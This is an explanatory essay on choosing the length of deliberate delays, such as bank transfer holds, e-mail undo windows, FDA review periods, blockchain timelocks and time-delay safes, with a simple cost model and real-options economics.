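# How long a deliberate delay on automated actions should be

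## What a deliberate delay does

A deliberate delay is a wait that someone imposes on purpose between deciding to act and acting. Banks hold large transfers for a day, e-mail programs hold outgoing messages for a few seconds, and competition authorities hold mergers for weeks, so that a person or a monitoring program can catch an error or an attack before it takes effect. The wait also postpones every action that had nothing wrong with it. The harm or lost benefit from acting later is called the latency cost, and choosing a length means weighing it against the errors that a longer wait would catch.

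### A bank transfer in Singapore

On 15 October 2025, seven major retail banks in Singapore began to hold or reject digital transfers that quickly drain an account. The rule covers current and savings accounts with at least S$50,000 and applies when a transfer would bring total withdrawals over 24 hours to more than half of the balance, according to the Association of Banks in Singapore's *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 October 2025* (2025).

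Suppose a customer with S$100,000 in an account sends S$30,000 at nine in the morning and S$25,000 at three in the afternoon. The morning transfer leaves at once. The afternoon transfer brings the total to 55 percent of the balance, so the bank holds it and immediately notifies the customer in the banking app or on the website. The customer can cancel it during the next 24 hours. If the customer does nothing, the bank releases the money at three the next afternoon. To send it sooner, the customer has to verify the transfer with the bank at a branch, at a cash machine or by phone. The hold can't stop or recover money that has already left the account, including the first S$30,000.

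The association calls the 24 hours a "cognitive break" for people who authorised a payment under a scammer's influence. It is up to the victim to cancel, so the hold helps only if they begin to doubt the scammer's story within a day. The association also credits the banks' security measures with averting S$78 million in scam losses in the first seven months of 2025, but the hold began after those months, so the figure is not evidence of its effect. The banks argue in the association's *FAQs On Banks’ Enhanced Fraud Surveillance Safeguards Against Rapid Account Draining* (2025) that a threshold below S$50,000 would produce too many false alerts. Neither document explains why the wait is 24 hours rather than six or 48.

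India's central bank, facing a similar problem, proposed a very different delay of one hour on transfers above 10,000 rupees (about US$108) through fast payment networks, according to Reuters' *India mulls payment lags, checks for senior citizens as digital fraud rises* (2026). The bank's reasoning, according to Khaleej Times' *India's central bank plans 1-hr delay for digital payments above Rs10,000* (2026), was that the start of a transaction is followed by a "golden hour" in which the victim can check the request or talk to someone they trust.

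### Slowness, caps and approvals

A deliberate delay holds an action back so that someone can cancel it. Gmail could send a message instantly, but Ask Leo!'s *How Does “Undo Send” Work?* explains that "Undo Send" is really a "delay send", in which Gmail waits after the click so that the user can still stop the message. A payment that takes two days because banks settle their accounts in batches is slow, but the delay isn't there to allow cancellation. Somebody may happen to catch a mistake in that time, but nobody has set up a notice, a cancel button or a person to press it.

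A cap on the rate of actions limits each day's loss even if no one notices the theft that day, whereas a delay can save the full amount but only if someone notices. Some banks let customers set their own daily transfer limit, and Beren (2026), in *Her Bank Lets Her Set Her Own Daily Limit on Transfers*, points out that a low limit can reduce a scammer's haul to a single day's worth. With a limit of S$5,000 a day, a thief needs 20 days to empty an account of S$100,000, so a cap also gives people time to detect the theft, though the customer loses more money each day until they do.

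Requiring approval need not delay an action, since a supervisor can say yes within two seconds. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using generative AI models to build, defend and test software, distinguishes a person "in the loop", who approves each action, from a person "on the loop", who sets limits in advance, watches the machine work within them and can veto or halt it. Human reviewers in that scheme need enough time for the decision, so a rushed approval is worth less than it appears. Stähle, Jansen op de Haar and colleagues (2025) made a similar distinction in *A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics*, which classifies 207 human and software agents in 90 data-analysis systems. An agent in their scheme may act at once, after a fixed time, after a time it calculates from some metric, or when another agent acknowledges the action. Only the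 last option depends on another agent's consent, and it has no set length.

### What happens when the time runs out

Every delay needs a rule for what happens if nobody responds. With a veto window, the action goes ahead after the delay unless someone stops it; with an approval hold, it goes ahead only if someone approves. The Singapore hold is a veto window, an idea familiar in automation research. *A Glance into the Future of Human Computer Interactions* (2011) includes a table of automation levels in which, just below full automation, the user has a fixed period to veto the system's choice before the system carries it out.

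Apple uses an approval hold on iPhones. When the phone is away from familiar places such as home or work, anyone who wants to change the Apple Account password must pass a face or fingerprint scan, wait an hour and pass the scan again, according to Apple's *About Stolen Device Protection for iPhone*. Without the second scan, the password doesn't change.

The safety of a veto window depends on its length. An error discovered just after a 24-hour window closes has already done its harm, whereas a longer window would have allowed someone to stop it. In an approval hold, safety comes mostly from the check, because an unattended request stays blocked, and the length mainly determines how burdensome the hold is. Apple's one-hour delay does add some protection, because a thief who forces the owner through one scan would still need the owner's face or finger an hour later.

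American drug law has used both approval and non-approval as the default when the regulator does not act in time. In 1960, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had 60 days to object to a new drug application. Frances Kelsey, in *Autobiographical Reflections*, recalled that if the agency had no objection, or forgot that the 60 days had passed, the drug "automatically became approved". In 1962 Congress reversed the default. The U.S. Supreme Court later wrote that an application had previously taken effect unless the agency issued an order against it, and that the amended law required the agency's affirmative approval. The FDA still had a deadline of 180 days to approve the application or offer the company a hearing, but a drug could no longer go on the market just because the agency missed it.

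The FDA still has a veto window at an earlier stage. Under its *IND Application Procedures*, a company may begin testing a new drug in people 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the FDA imposes a hold. To sell the drug, the company needs an approval in effect under section 505 of the statute in the Social Security Administration's *P.L. 75–717* (1938).

| Action | Wait | Who can intervene | If nobody does |
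|---|---|---|---|
| Large bank transfer, Singapore | 24 hours | The customer cancels | The money leaves |
| Gmail message | 5 to 30 seconds | The sender clicks "Undo" | The message leaves |
| US drug application before the 1962 law | 60 days | The FDA objects | The company may sell |
| US drug trial today | 30 days | The FDA imposes a hold | The trial may begin |
| Apple Account password, away from home | 1 hour | The owner passes a second scan | The password stays |
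| Sale of a new US drug today | Until the FDA decides | The FDA approves | No sale |

### What the wait is for

A delay can buy several different things, and a length that suits one purpose may be useless for another:

- Noticing a mistake: Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages* offers a choice of 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds in which to retract an e-mail.
- Stopping an attacker: Apple's hour gives the owner of a stolen iPhone time to mark it as lost.
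- Letting affected people leave: users of a financial program can take their money out before a new rule takes effect.
- Letting a temper cool: some US states make gun buyers wait several days for the weapon. This is a cooling-off period, a term that also covers a legal right to cancel a purchase for a set time.
- Letting information arrive: evidence against the sedative thalidomide reached the United States while the FDA was still reviewing it.

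The thalidomide case shows how much the last purpose can depend on the length of the delay. Kelsey, who was new at the FDA, received the application in early September 1960, and a single 60-day window would have closed in early November. On 31 December, the British Medical Journal printed a letter linking the drug to nerve damage, but a mail problem kept the issue from reaching the agency until late January or early February. The window was still open only because Kelsey and two colleagues had found the evidence incomplete. In WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024), an FDA historian says that requests for more information reset the clock several times. The nerve damage prompted Kelsey to ask about use in pregnancy, and before the company had satisfied the agency, news of deformed babies came from Europe. That information existed because people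 elsewhere were already taking the drug, and it would not have appeared if every country had waited.

### Too short, too long, or unwatched

A delay must be long enough for someone or something to notice the problem (the detection time) and then stop the action or get its victims out of reach (the reaction time). Safe makers compare the sum of these two times with the protection time, which is how long the barrier holds. Gmail delays sending an email by five seconds by default, but the Vermont College of Fine Arts' *Recall an email you just sent* advises users to choose at least ten, since five "isn’t very long to realize you made a mistake".

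The usable part of a delay can also be much shorter than its official length. The American rule in eCFR's *Preauthorized transfers* requires the payee or the bank to send the customer written notice at least 10 days before an automatic payment whose amount has changed. The customer can stop the payment up to three business days before it is due. Depending on the weekday, that usually leaves five to seven days to act, minus the time the notice spends in the post.

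A delay that is too long also does harm. Before the Singapore rule came in, DollarsAndSense's *How Long Will It Take To Transfer S$1 million* estimated that moving a large sum under it would take at least a few days. Fintech News Singapore reported complaints from newspaper readers, one of whom objected to the hold on transfers to a customer's own account at another bank. The banks replied that they cannot verify who owns an account elsewhere. Merrell, the company that wanted to sell thalidomide in America, had hoped to launch it in time for Christmas, when sedatives sold well, but was still waiting for approval as a second Christmas approached. If the drug had been safe, the delay would have harmed patients too.

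People who find a delay too burdensome look for ways around it. The University System of New Hampshire's *Security Delays with Stolen Device Protection* warns that Apple's one-hour delay applies even to legitimate troubleshooting, such as signing out of an account, and iDownloadBlog's *Why and how to turn off Stolen Device Protection on iPhone* explains how to avoid it by disabling the feature. Singapore's banks ruled out this workaround. OCBC's *Shared Responsibility Framework* tells customers that they cannot opt out of the delay, and they cannot clear a recipient in advance either. The rule does not cover cash withdrawals at branches and machines, so a scammer could still try to persuade a customer to withdraw cash.

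A veto window that nobody watches delays actions as much as any other but gives almost no protection. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) reports that when Kelsey arrived at the FDA, seven full-time and four part-time staff reviewed all the new drug applications in the country, and a drug could go on sale without any review if they missed its deadline. The FDA used a reminder on the fifty-ninth day to guard against this. Kelsey remembered a constant fear of someone "being asleep at the switch", and understood that it had happened once. The same neglect under an approval hold would have kept drugs, including good ones, off the market.

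### Irreversibility

An action is irreversible to the extent that nobody can undo its effects without excessive effort or expense. If a bank can recall a mistaken payment a week later, someone can catch the mistake after the payment is sent, so a delay beforehand adds little except latency. If nobody can recall the payment, someone has to catch the mistake before it is sent.

The size of an action is a poor guide by itself to whether it needs a delay, because the loss also depends on how much can be recovered. If a bank could recover 95 percent of a S$100,000 payment, S$5,000 is at risk. A S$10,000 payment to a thief who withdraws it within minutes puts the full amount at risk, so there is more reason to delay it. An e-mail may involve no money, but it cannot be recalled after the cancellation period ends, as the University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send* notes. *Builder, Defender,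 Breaker* applies the same test to software agents, allowing them to act without approval of each step only where the action is reversible and its consequences are bounded.

It helps to ask whether the effects of a decision can be reversed, not only whether the decision can. The FDA could withdraw a drug's approval, which Kelsey called "quite a tedious procedure", but that could not have undone the injuries thalidomide caused. According to *Part III* of the FDA's own history, the drug deformed thousands of newborns outside the United States. The effects of waiting can also be irreversible. A customer whose transfer arrives a day late may miss the price at which they meant to buy shares, and a delayed repair to a computer system may come after a thief has already broken in.

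### Blockchains, smart contracts and token votes

A blockchain, such as Bitcoin or Ethereum, is a ledger of transactions that many independent computers copy and extend under common rules. No bank can reverse an entry, so a person who sends money to a thief can usually get it back only if the thief agrees.

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold money and runs as written whenever someone sends it a valid instruction. It can take deposits and make loans without staff. Its developers often leave a way to change the code or its settings, and whoever can make those changes may control the money.

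Many projects give this control to the holders of a token, a tradable unit that works somewhat like a voting share. Holders usually vote in proportion to the tokens they have. According to OpenZeppelin, a company that publishes code for smart contracts, they vote on matters including upgrades, settings, grants and management of the project's treasury. Someone who buys or borrows enough tokens may be able to outvote everyone else, and an honest majority can pass a proposal with a bug in it.

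Projects guard against both dangers with a timelock, which is code that blocks an approved change from being executed until a set time has passed. In OpenZeppelin's *Timelock Controller*, an account with the proposer role schedules a change and so starts a timer. An account with the canceller role can remove the change at any point before it is executed, and if a proposer schedules it again, the timer restarts from zero. Once the time is up, an executor can carry out the change without a new vote, so the delay serves as a veto window.

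Ordinary users cannot veto a change in this design. They can try to persuade a canceller, or they can withdraw their money during the exit window, which is the time they have before the change takes effect. Hyperlane's *Govern with timelocks*, a guide for operators of links between blockchains, recommends timelocks especially for changes that are important but rarely urgent. After the initial set-up, anyone who wants to alter the minimum delay must also schedule that change and wait out the existing delay, so an attacker who wins a vote cannot begin by setting the delay to zero.

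## A simple model of the best length

The best length for a veto window depends on how often actions go wrong, how much damage a bad one does, how soon someone would stop it, and how much is lost with each hour of waiting. A model with made-up numbers illustrates how these factors combine.

Suppose that an action is bad with probability p, and that a bad action does damage L if it goes ahead. Each hour of delay costs c. F(T) is the probability that someone catches and stops a bad action within T hours, so it covers both detection and reaction. The expected cost of a delay of T hours is

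pL(1 − F(T)) + cT

where pL(1 − F(T)) is the expected damage from errors that nobody stops in time, and cT is the latency cost.

An extra hour is worth waiting as long as it prevents more damage than it costs. If f(T) is the rate at which catches arrive after T hours, the next hour prevents about pL·f(T) of expected damage. The best length is the point at which this has fallen to the cost of an hour:

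pL·f(T) = c

The hourly cost of waiting may be an expected loss. If a good action is worth $200,000 and the opportunity has a 0.5 percent chance of disappearing each hour, waiting costs an average of $1,000 an hour.

### A worked example

In the easiest case, an error that has gone unnoticed for two days is as likely to come to light in the next hour as one that is ten minutes old. Catching times then follow an exponential distribution, F(T) = 1 − e^(−λT), in which 1/λ is the mean catching time. The best length is

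T = (1/λ) · ln(λpL/c)

or zero if the logarithm is negative.

Suppose an action has a 1 percent chance of being bad, a bad action does $10 million in damage, waiting costs $1,000 an hour, and catching a bad action takes 12 hours on average. Letting the action go ahead at once has an expected cost of $100,000. Waiting at first reduces expected damage by about $8,300 an hour, but this rate falls as fewer uncaught errors remain, and after about 25 hours it equals the $1,000 hourly cost of waiting. A delay of that length stops 88 percent of bad actions.

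| Delay | Expected damage | Cost of waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| 12 hours | $36,800 | $12,000 | $48,800 |
| 25 hours | $12,500 | $25,000 | $37,500 |
| 48 hours | $1,800 | $48,000 | $49,800 |
| One week | Less than $1 | $168,000 | $168,000 |

A delay half or twice the best length costs about a third more than the best one, so a rough estimate of the best length is good enough here. A week's delay stops practically every error but is still worse than no delay. If the possible damage were less than $1.2 million, even the first hour of delay would cost more than it saved, so the action should go ahead at once.

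### How the length grows with the stakes

If the damage is ten times larger, at $100 million, the best delay is about 53 hours, only about twice as long. At $1 billion, it is 81 hours. Each tenfold increase in damage adds 28 hours, because waiting that much longer cuts the number of uncaught errors to a tenth, which exactly offsets the increase. The best delay therefore grows with the logarithm of the damage.

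The result depends on the exponential distribution. Many errors may come to light within hours while a few stay hidden for weeks, such as a bug in a function that people rarely use. Catching times of this kind have a heavy tail, and a common formula for them is

1 − F(T) = (1 + T/s)^(−a)

where s sets the time scale and a smaller a means a heavier tail. The best length is then

T = s · [(apL/cs)^(1/(a+1)) − 1]

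For large stakes this grows as a power of L. If a is 2, it grows roughly as the cube root, so a thousand times the stakes eventually calls for ten times the delay. Setting s to 12 hours keeps the mean catching time at 12 hours and allows a direct comparison:

| Damage from a bad action | Best delay, exponential | Best delay, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 25 hours | 19 hours |
| $100 million | 53 hours | 54 hours |
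| $1 billion | 81 hours | 130 hours |
| $10 billion | 108 hours | 295 hours |

At $10 million, the heavy tail makes the best delay shorter, because half of the errors come to light in the first five hours and the rest emerge too slowly to be worth waiting for. At $10 billion, the slower errors are worth waiting for, and the heavy tail lengthens the best delay from four and a half days to 12. An organisation that sets longer delays for larger actions therefore needs to know how long its slowest errors take to catch, which it cannot work out from the average catching time.

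Errors that nobody would ever notice shorten the best delay. If half of all bad actions are undetectable, a delay can prevent only half of the damage, and the best length in the original example falls from 25 hours to 17. Undetectable errors may be the larger worry, but a longer delay would not prevent them.

### When nobody can react in time

People need time to read an alert, agree that it is serious and find someone with the power to act on it. Suppose nobody can stop a bad action in less than D hours, and after that point people catch bad actions in the same pattern as before. A delay shorter than D then costs money without stopping any bad actions, so the best length is either zero or longer than D.

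With a minimum reaction time of 24 hours, the best delay in the example is 49 hours, at a total cost of about $61,000. A 24-hour delay would cost $124,000, more than the $100,000 for no delay, because it would end just as people became able to respond. An organisation that chose 24 hours as a compromise between zero and 49 would therefore lose more than it would with either.

A small change in the minimum reaction time can also change the best delay abruptly. If the minimum reaction time is 62 hours, the best delay is 87 hours. If it is 63 hours, the best delay is zero, because the cost of waiting through the useless early hours now exceeds the benefit of the later ones. The equation pL·f(T) = c still gives 88 hours in that case, so anyone who uses it has to compare the result with no delay.

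### When waiting becomes more expensive

Some delays cost more per hour the longer they last. If a fault lets thieves take money from a system, for example, more of them may exploit it as word spreads, so each hour without a repair does more harm than the last. In the model, the hourly cost after T hours replaces the constant c. If that cost starts at $1,000 and rises by $100 every hour, the best delay falls from 25 hours to about 15 for a $10 million risk, and from 53 hours to about 35 for a $100 million risk.

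A repair can be urgent enough to justify no delay. If losses continue at more than about $8,300 an hour until the repair is made, the best delay in the model is zero, even if the repair itself has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 million of damage. Compound, a lending program on a blockchain, had to wait to make such a repair in 2021.

A single delay for every action has to balance routine changes against emergencies. Suppose waiting costs $1,000 an hour for 99 actions out of 100, but $500,000 an hour for the remaining one, an emergency repair. The average cost is then about $6,000 an hour, and the best common delay drops from 25 hours to four, which removes most of the protection from the other 99 actions. A separate fast route for emergencies would avoid this, but attackers would try to use it too, so p would be higher for actions that took it.

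### The value of waiting in economics

Since at least the 1970s, economists have studied the similar question of when to make an irreversible investment. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in the same year, introduced quasi-option value, the value of postponing an irreversible choice because information may arrive.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out a basic version with two periods. An owner can develop a piece of land now, or preserve it and decide again later, when the benefits of each use have become clear. Development is permanent. Suppose that in the later period development will be worth 60, while preservation will be worth either 0 or 100 with equal probability. An owner who had to settle the later use today would choose development, because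 60 is more than the average of 50. An owner who can wait will develop if preservation turns out to be worth 0 and preserve if it turns out to be worth 100, for an average of 80. The difference of 20 is the quasi-option value. In general it is

E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve])

where E stands for the average over what might happen. It is never negative, and it does not depend on a dislike of risk. It is a benefit of keeping the land undeveloped for now, and the owner still has to weigh it against the income that development would have brought in the meantime.

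*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck 1990) illustrates that comparison with a well-known factory example. A firm can spend $800 on a factory that will make one widget a year forever, with no running costs. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will either rise to $150 or fall to $50, with equal probability, and then stay there. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the expected income is worth $1,100, so building now brings an expected profit of $300. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price rises, it has an even chance of an $850 profit next year. That chance is worth $386 today, so waiting is better even though building now is profitable. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty* uses the same example with the dollar amounts doubled, so building now is worth $600 and waiting is worth $773.

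If the firm waits, it loses a year's income. Pindyck calculates that if the factory cost less than $642, this loss would outweigh the benefit of avoiding a bad investment, so the firm should build at once. The more a delay costs, the less it matters that the investment is irreversible.

In the factory example all of the uncertainty disappears after a year. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, study projects whose value keeps moving at random. The best policy is to invest the first time the value reaches a threshold, which lies above the cost of the project. If the value has no general tendency to rise or fall, the threshold is β/(β − 1) times the cost, where β is the number above one that solves

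½σ²β(β − 1) = r

Here σ is the volatility of the project's value and r is the interest rate. With a volatility of 20 percent a year and an interest rate of 4 percent, β is 2, and the investor should wait until the project is worth twice what it costs. In *Sunk Costs and Real Options in Antitrust*, Pindyck (2005) applies these figures to a $100 million factory, which the firm should build when it is worth $200 million. If volatility is 30 percent, the firm should wait until the factory is worth more than $270 million.

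Such high thresholds depend partly on how the value moves. Boyarchenko and Levendorskiǐ, in *Real Options and the Universal Bad News Principle*, argue that the large gap between cost and threshold is partly an artefact of the standard model, in which prices move continuously. If some of the movement comes in sudden jumps, with the same overall variance, the threshold is lower. Similarly, the best wait can be very different for exponential and heavy-tailed catching times, even if they have the same average.

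### The bad news principle

The closest match to the delay model is in Ben Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980). An investor can commit to a project now or wait another period, which makes the project more expensive. The investor should commit only if the cost of delay is greater than the probability that news in the next period will reveal a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of the mistake. In the delay model, the cost of an hour is c, the chance that a mistake comes to light in the next hour is about p·f(T), and its size is L. The two sides are equal when pL·f(T) = c.

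The investor has a reason to wait only if the news might be bad. Good news, however good, would not change the decision to invest, so waiting for it gains nothing. Bernanke concludes that it can be right to invest immediately in a project with a small expected profit and postpone one with a huge expected profit, if waiting is more likely to reveal that the second project is a mistake. By the same reasoning, a large expected benefit does not show that an automated action should skip its delay. The benefit affects the best length only through how much is lost by receiving it later.

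Bernanke also points out that uncertainty which is unlikely to shrink soon does not affect the decision. In one of the paper's examples, an economy imports energy from suppliers who have just formed a cartel. Firms do not know whether the cartel will last, so they do not know whether to build factories that save energy or factories that use a lot of it. Waiting makes sense if they will soon find out, but if they expect to be just as unsure in a year, they would only lose a year of production by waiting.

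### How a fixed delay differs from an investor's wait

An investor can decide each day whether to keep waiting, whereas a fixed delay has a preset length. This difference matters little if the only possible news is an alarm. In the worked example, 25 hours without an alarm reduce the chance that the action is bad from 1 percent to about 0.12 percent. Someone who could stop waiting at any time would have learned only that no alarm had come, and would let the action go ahead at about the same hour.

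The difference becomes large if the reviewer can also clear an action. Suppose the reviewer still takes 12 hours on average but reports sound actions as well as bad ones. If an action can go ahead as soon as it is cleared, the average cost of waiting is $12,000 and no bad action gets through. With a fixed delay, the lowest possible total cost is about $37,000, because good actions have to wait 25 hours even if the reviewer cleared them after two, and some reviews of bad actions finish too late.

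There are still reasons to fix the length. If someone can end a delay early, an attacker can deceive, bribe or impersonate that person. A fixed delay also tells users how long they have to withdraw their money. Choosing a fixed delay is more like a problem from robotics than like the investor's problem. In *Optimization of Waiting Time in H-R Coordination* (Someshwar and Kerner, 2017), a robot on a timer brings metal blocks to a worker whose own timing varies. If the robot's cycle is too short, it makes wasted trips, and if it is too long, the worker stands idle. The paper finds the cycle time with the lowest expected cost for a worker whose delays follow a uniform distribution and for one whose delays follow an exponential distribution.

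An investor's wait and a fixed delay are both worthless if no information arrives. In the delay model, F(T) then stays at zero, and so does the best length. According to Fisher, the option to postpone an investment has value only because the investor learns something by waiting. Hanemann (1985) notes in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time whether or not anyone developed the land.

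This assumption often fails. Pindyck gives the example of a research programme whose cost becomes clear only as the firm spends money on it, which is a reason to start early. If firms can instead learn from each other's programmes, each has a reason to let the others go first, and none may begin. Some software faults appear only when the software runs. Delaying a software change for a week won't reveal them unless someone tests the change during that week, and releasing it to a few users first may reveal more.

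### What is hard to estimate

To use the model, an organisation would have to estimate p, F and L from its own records, but serious errors are usually rare. If 100 actions have gone ahead without a bad one, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 percent. In the worked example, the best delay is 39 hours at that rate and zero at a rate of 0.1 percent.

Underestimating the error rate is worse than overestimating it by the same factor. Suppose an organisation assumes a rate of 1 percent and sets a delay of 25 hours. If the true rate is 10 percent, the best delay is 53 hours, and the 25-hour delay costs about $80,000 more per action. If the true rate is 0.1 percent, the 25-hour delay costs about $17,000 more per action than no delay. An organisation that thinks the two mistakes are equally likely should therefore choose a delay somewhat longer than the one that would be best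 if its estimate were correct.

The catching time is even harder to estimate, because the records leave out errors that nobody noticed. Records from a system with a 24-hour delay can show how many errors people caught in the first 24 hours, but not how many they would have caught on the third day. Those later catches determine whether the distribution has a heavy tail. Past accidents may also be a poor guide to attacks, since an attacker can act on a weekend or disguise a harmful change as a routine one.

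An error in the mean catching time can move the best delay in either direction. If the mean is 24 hours instead of 12, the best delay rises from 25 hours to 34. With a mean of 48 hours it is 35 hours, but with a mean of 72 it falls to 24, and from 100 onwards it is zero, because errors are then caught too rarely to justify waiting. Slower detection therefore justifies a longer delay only up to a point. Faster detection helps more reliably than a longer delay does. Cutting the mean from 12 hours to six would shorten the best delay to 17 hours and reduce the total cost from about $37,000 to $23,000 per action.

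The size of the damage is difficult to estimate because a few very large losses can account for most of the average. Suppose that 99 out of 100 bad actions cost $1 million each and the other one costs $901 million. The average is $10 million, and the best delay in the model is 25 hours. But an organisation that has seen 50 bad actions has a 60 percent chance of never having seen the large loss. It would then estimate the average at $1 million, for which the best delay is zero. If the organisation can recognise the dangerous actions in advance, it can set a separate delay for them. Assuming that large and small actions go wrong equally often, the best delay is zero for the small ones and about 79 hours for the large ones.

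## Safes, vaults and delayed withdrawals

No safe keeps a burglar out indefinitely. It holds for some number of minutes, which is enough if someone arrives before they run out. In 1999 the security writer Winn Schwartau turned this idea into a rule for protecting computer networks:

P > D + R

P, D and R are the protection, detection and reaction times. The rule also explains why, in the cost model, a delay that ended just as people became able to respond was worse than no delay at all.

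### A jewellery shop

Schwartau gives the example of a jewellery shop with a plate-glass window. One hammer blow breaks the glass, so the protection time (P) is zero. The shop's sensors detect the break within a second (D). The alarm takes 20 seconds to call the police, who need 20 seconds to assess the call and another 20 to send a car. The car takes one to four minutes to arrive. Schwartau sets the reaction time (R) at two minutes, which is as long as the robbers allow themselves, so D + R is 121 seconds.

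When P is zero, this sum is the exposure time, E, during which an attacker can act freely:

E = D + R

The shop fails the rule, but its owner can estimate how much jewellery a thief could carry off in 121 seconds and insure against that loss. But two minutes is the fastest response on Schwartau's list, and with the slowest car the exposure time is 301 seconds, about two and a half times as long.

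Schwartau assumes that P is zero for computer networks too, because nobody can measure how long their defences will hold. Suppose a program detects an intrusion in 10 seconds. Alerting the staff takes two minutes, someone needs five minutes to get where they can act, and the repair takes two more. The exposure time is nine minutes and 10 seconds, and reaction accounts for 98 percent of it, so a faster detector would barely shorten it.

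### Safes rated in minutes

A safe's protection time is easier to measure. Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing company, has technicians attack sample safes with specified tools. A TL-15 rating means the safe resisted hand tools and portable power tools for 15 minutes, and a TL-30 rating means it resisted a wider range of tools for 30 minutes. The test counts only the time when a tool is working on the safe, so a real burglary with the same tools and skill would take longer.

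The rating measures only how long the safe resists attack (P), so the buyer has to arrange detection (D) and response (R). In a shop with an alarm and the slowest response in Schwartau's example, detection and response finish almost 10 minutes before a TL-15 safe's rated 15 minutes run out. In an empty building without an alarm, the same safe only delays a burglar by 15 minutes.

### Time-delay safes

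A robber can get into even a strong safe by forcing an employee to open it. A time-delay safe has an electronic timer that keeps it shut for a set period after someone enters the correct combination. Ontario requires these safes in pharmacies and prohibits override codes, keys and other ways to bypass the timer, according to the Ontario Association of Chiefs of Police. A pharmacist therefore cannot open the safe sooner, even under threat.

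British Columbia, the first Canadian province to require time-delay safes, set a minimum delay of five minutes for narcotics in 2015. The average pharmacy robbery took less than two minutes and some took under 35 seconds, according to the College of Pharmacists of BC's *Time-delay safes across BC to reduce pharmacy robberies* (2015). Five minutes is more than twice the average, but the announcement includes no calculation to support choosing five minutes over three or 10.

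Bank robbers stay somewhat longer. Mastrobuoni and Rivers (2018), in *Optimizing Criminal Behaviour and the Disutility of Prison*, studied 4,969 Italian bank robberies from 2005 to 2007 that lasted up to half an hour. The average was 4.27 minutes, and about 5 percent lasted more than 10. They excluded another 4.3 percent of robberies that lasted more than 30 minutes, in which the robbers may have been after the vault rather than the tills. Including those, a 10-minute delay would have outlasted roughly nine robberies in 10.

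The paper treats the length of a robbery as a choice. Another minute inside brings more money but also another chance of arrest. The robber should leave when the two balance:

y = λ(yt + K)

Here y is the money collected per minute, λ is the chance that the police arrive in the next minute, and t is the number of minutes already spent inside. K is the amount the robber would pay to avoid prison. An arrest costs the robber both K and the money collected so far. *Everybody Stay Cool, This Is a Robbery* (Mastrobuoni, 2009), an earlier analysis of Italian robberies from the same years, estimated that each extra minute brought in about 1,000 euros.

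A time-delay safe limits the robber's haul to whatever is in the tills until the timer runs out, while the risk of arrest continues. In the Italian data, police caught robbers inside the bank in about 4 percent of cases, or a little under 1 percent for each minute of robbery. For a robber who would otherwise leave after two minutes, a five-minute wait adds between four and five percentage points to the risk, more than tripling it. Mastrobuoni also found that the risk per minute rises the longer a robbery lasts, so the added minutes would be more dangerous than the first two.

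### Robberies before and after

Regulators and pharmacy chains have reported large falls in robberies after pharmacies installed time-delay safes. The figures below come from the launch announcement in British Columbia, the College of Pharmacists of BC's *DRUGSAFEBC UPDATE* (2016), the Alberta College of Pharmacy's *Safer pharmacies, safer communities* (2023) and CVS Health's *Preventing Pharmacy Diversion with Time Delay Safes* (2019).

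| Pharmacies | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Walgreens, Washington State (2009) | 24 robberies | 3, six months later |
| British Columbia (September 2015) | 41 in eight and a half months | 8 in ten months |
| CVS, Indianapolis (2015) | Not given | 70 percent fewer by 2019 |
| Calgary (July 2022) | 89 in 2021 | 3 in almost nine months of 2023 |

None of these comparisons has a control group, and the safes usually arrived when robberies were unusually common, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. In Peel Region, next to Toronto, robberies rose by 234 percent in 2021 and another 400 percent in 2022, then fell by 59 percent in 2023 and 75 percent in 2024, according to Peel Regional Police's *Crime Prevention Week* (2025). The police credit measures that included the safes. But together these changes leave robberies about 70 percent above their 2020 level, so part of the fall may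 have been the end of a crime wave.

Other measures often began at the same time as the safes. Indianapolis Business Journal reported that Walgreens and CVS had also added armed guards at some Indianapolis stores, and that prosecutors had indicted 35 people over 62 robberies. Removing a gang of that size could reduce robberies even if the pharmacies changed nothing. CVS attributes the 70 percent fall to the safes together with other measures.

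The Alberta regulator also cites a 94 percent fall in robberies in British Columbia, but that estimate applies only to Vancouver. It comes from a regression on monthly police counts that adjusts for seasons and longer trends. A version with more control variables gives 83 percent. The same method found no effect on Vancouver Island, where robberies were too rare for a change to show clearly. Vancouver's robberies appear to have started falling in 2014, before the rule. The rule also required cameras, motion sensors and warning signs, so even a precise estimate would not isolate the effect of the delay.

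The safes probably reduce robberies, since large falls followed their introduction in several places and in different years. The size of the effect is much less certain. These comparisons also provide little evidence about the best length of delay, because none of them tested one delay against another.

### Deterring a robber and interrupting one

A delay deters robbers only if they know about it. An Edmonton detective told the Alberta College of Pharmacy that robbers probably won't attempt a robbery if they know "they’re going to have to stand around and wait". British Columbia therefore requires a sign at every door and window of a pharmacy, and CVS also puts up prominent signs.

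The timing in British Columbia suggests that publicity mattered. Existing pharmacies had three years to comply with the new rules, yet robberies fell from almost five a month to fewer than one within the first ten months. Robbers may have stayed away from some pharmacies that did not yet have the safe.

A delay can interrupt a robbery without a sign, but only if someone comes. The slowest response in Schwartau's jewellery shop took 301 seconds, one second longer than a five-minute delay. If the nearest police officer is 20 minutes away, a five-minute delay will rarely lead to an arrest at the scene, although it may still persuade a robber to leave without the drugs.

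A delay meant to deter robbers has to be longer than they are willing to stay, which in pharmacies is about two minutes. One meant to interrupt them has to be longer than D + R, which depends on the alarm and the local police. A delay long enough only to deter could stop working if robbers learn that nobody comes before it ends. Some robbers have kept trying in Peel Region, where 75 percent of attempted robberies in 2025 were unsuccessful.

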